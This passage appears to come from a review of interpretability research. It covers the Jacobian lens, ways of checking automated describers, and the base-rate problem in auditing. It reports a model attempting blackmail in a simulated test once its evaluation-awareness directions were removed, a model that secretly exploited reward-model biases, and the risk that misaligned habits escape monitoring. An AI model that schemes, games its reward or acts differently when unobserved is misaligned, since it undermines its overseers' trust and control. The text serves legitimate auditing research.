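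Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adding that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, affects the final layer at that token and every later one, $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records this effect, and they average it over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

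$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt. For a new activation $h_\ell$, the lens applies this matrix and then the model's own output matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

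The J-space is the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for. In the layers where the lists make sense, from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes these directions as a few dozen concepts at a time. That may overstate the number of concepts, because several directions can stand for one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the earlier words were detectable at any one comma, and only one or two at a single layer.

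This small share has a large effect on behaviour, so a component's share of variance is a poor guide to its influence. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. When they replaced only the J-space part with another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest, rescaled to the same strength.

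Much of what the model does barely depends on the J-space. When researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across a range of layers, the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage. But its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero, and it became worse at summarising and translating than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did better on maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

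The two kinds of processing can even use the same information. To continue a passage with lines of equal length, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to report the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

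Words can describe more than the 10% figure suggests. For example, "the number of characters in this line" accurately describes something the model was using outside the J-space. The lens also misses many concepts that have no single-token name, and its lists don't show how concepts relate to each other. Natural-language autoencoders rebuild 60% to 80% of the variance from text, so text can carry much more than a tenth of an activation, although a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Nobody yet knows how much of a model's processing a describer could accurately put into words.

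The results suggest a risk in relying on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

Researchers have checked explanations in five ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest: plausibility, reconstruction, predicting activations, predicting behaviour and intervention. A careful use of one check can still give stronger evidence than a careless use of the next.

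Plausibility means only that a description fits what a reader expects. Much early research on neural networks established no more than this. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers inspected individual neurons by hand and reported qualitative findings. A plausible description can be false, and readers can reject a true one because it looks strange. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes could not make sense of the top words in their lists, and they don't know whether those words were noise or real content they failed to recognise.

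Scoring descriptions by reconstruction is automatic and needs no known answers, but a natural-language autoencoder whose training began on falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The score also gives every unit of variance the same weight. Judging by the J-space results, a description could therefore omit the whole J-space component and lose perhaps a tenth of the score, even though that component might determine the model's answer.

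Predicting activations is a somewhat stricter test, because the simulator uses the ordinary meaning of a description, and a false description usually leads to worse predictions. But the test passages may not include the cases that would expose an error, such as a sentence about Thursday for a neuron described as responding to days of the week. The test also can't show whether the neuron affects the output.

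Predicting behaviour is closer to what an auditor needs, provided that the explanation improves the prediction, which it often doesn't. A one-sentence rule predicts nearly all of GPT-2 small's choices of name, and Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of prompt edits as well from the transcript alone as with any of three interpretability tools. The comparison should therefore include a capable reader who gets the same text but no explanation. A correct account of a mechanism can also fail this test if the mechanism rarely affects the tested behaviour.

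Intervention is the strongest of the five because the evidence comes from changing the subject model itself. It is most convincing when the explanation predicts a particular new output. Damaging a component can change an answer for many reasons, but few explanations would predict that replacing "spider" with "ant" makes the model answer 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested such predictions more broadly by swapping one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weakly present in the lens.

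Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about which part of a representation carries the reasoning. On two-step questions like the one about the spider, swapping the part outside the J-space changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, but most of this effect passed back through the J-space. When the researchers repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the figure fell to 6%.

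They also considered whether the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". In that case, swapping the animal and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. Interventions can still miss backup mechanisms, like the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others are removed, and can push activations into states that the model would never reach by itself.

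### Why most alarms can be false

Testing a claim by intervention takes at least one extra run of the model, so an auditor can't test millions of descriptions this way. The auditor could instead have a describer flag suspicious cases, then test only those. Testing the flagged cases is essential, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000,000 descriptions and 1% of them, or 10,000, concern a real problem. The describer flags 90% of the real problems, which gives 9,000 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000, which gives 49,500 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

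$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 49{,}500} \approx 15\%$$

The describer is right about most individual cases, but harmless cases are so common that its false alarms outnumber the problems it correctly flags. Making it more sensitive would barely help, because even if it caught all 10,000 problems, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that share to 65%.

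Suppose the auditor runs a causal test on each of the 58,500 flagged cases, and the test confirms 90% of the real problems and 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 8,100 real problems and 2,475 false alarms, so 77% of the confirmed flags are right. The gain depends on the causal test making different mistakes from the describer. If the auditor instead checked the flags with a similar language model, and it confirmed 90% of the real problems but also half of the false alarms, only 25% of the confirmed flags would be right. Neither check would find the 1,000 problems that the describer never flagged.

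Real error rates can be in this range. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to build a measure of evaluation awareness, which flagged 4% of transcripts in a control set. Gurnee and colleagues ran a causal follow-up on a simulated scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 an incentive to blackmail an executive. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt. When they removed the directions for such words and reran the scenario, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13.

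This is good evidence that the words reflected something that influenced the model's behaviour. In most of the altered runs, though, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so the flagged suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

### Who explains the describer?

With automated description, people rely on one neural network for information about another. If nobody should trust a network on a safety question without understanding how it reached its answer, someone would have to explain the describer before using it. If that explanation came from a second describer, the second would need a third, and so on indefinitely.

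The weak point in this argument is its first assumption. A chemist can rely on litmus paper without knowing why it changes colour, as long as she has tried it on known acids and bases. People could likewise trust a describer based on its record. But auditors most need a describer where nobody knows the answer, and success at inferring a user's gender is little evidence that it can find a concealed objective. The probes in contrast-consistent search worked on many ordinary questions, but when the prompt changed they followed an irrelevant word or a character's opinion. The argument about an endless chain of describers therefore depends on how far a good record carries over to new cases.

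A describer could mislead the people who rely on it, either by mistake or because of aims it acquired in training. Transluce proposes using small, specialised describers to address this concern. A narrow task also makes a describer easier to test thoroughly. However, the decoders in the table are not small, since they start as copies of their subject models.

Bottlenecks are another way to reduce, but not eliminate, what people must take on trust. The concept labels in Predictive Concept Decoders come from another automated pipeline, and the describer writes the text in a natural-language autoencoder, including its false details.

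The most direct way to avoid having to trust a describer is to use evidence from another source. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, researchers found the faulty examples in the training data. The Jacobian lens can also provide such evidence, because it is a matrix calculated from the subject model. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model that, like the one in the natural-language autoencoder audit, secretly exploited the biases of reward models. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the lens's top 25 words, even for a question such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective.

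The researchers knew which words to count, though. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice them among more ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "chat". Gurnee and colleagues consider free-text describers more expressive, because they can state relations and ideas that need several words, but also more resource-intensive and more prone to confabulation. An auditor could use a describer to suggest what to look for, then check for the relevant words with the lens.

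### Whether a model explains itself best

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, the best describer would be the model itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training several models to explain the same subject model. (Steinhardt is one of the authors. The lead author, Belinda Li, is not the Li whose team tested whether decoders convey privileged information.)

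The subject model in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer learned to produce a sparse-autoencoder feature's Neuronpedia label from the feature's direction. The researchers then tested the explainers on held-out features and on full activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. Scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Held-out features: agreement with reference label | Held-out features: predicting activations | Full activations: predicting activations |
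|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, learned alignment | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting alignment | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Subject model without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

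The subject model was clearly better than Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different developer, and better on full activations than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did about as well on every measure. The larger Llama model also improved greatly when the researchers first trained a projection to convert the subject's activations into the larger model's format. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other. A closely related model can evidently have most of the advantage that "privileged access" implies is unique to the subject model.

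The reference labels were also flawed. They scored 43.3 when used to predict activations, slightly less than the trained model's own descriptions. Agreement with a reference label therefore partly measures how well an explainer imitates another automated system's mistakes.

Two further experiments avoid this problem because the correct answer comes from running the subject model. One replaced an activation from a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change and what it would become. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right about itself 5.0% of the time.

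The other experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicted what removing the hint would do. The trained Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers changed.

These gaps are large, but the researchers tested only one outside model on each task and no close relatives of Qwen. A copy of Qwen may also be able to predict the effect of a hint by answering the question without the hint, since it will probably choose what the original would have chosen. That would improve its predictions without requiring any insight into the mechanism.

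Self-explanation needs few examples, which is useful because reliable labels are expensive. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3-8B. However, the similarity that makes a model good at describing the subject model also makes its descriptions a less independent check, since a close copy may miss the same things. Li and colleagues write that people must always validate such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

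### Judgement and labels in circuit research

Circuit research only partly avoids the problem of trusting a describer. People choose the task, the prompts and the form of ablation, and Miller and colleagues showed how much those choices can change a circuit's faithfulness score. Gurnee and colleagues likewise chose by hand which words counted as signs of evaluation awareness before they removed the corresponding directions.

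Reading an attribution graph also depends on labels, because a graph with hundreds of nodes is hard to follow without them. Anthropic's researchers sometimes start from machine-written labels. A wrong label doesn't change the connections in the graph, but it can lead a researcher to test the wrong hypothesis or to group features that do different jobs. Labels that people write can mislead in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues found with features for addition.
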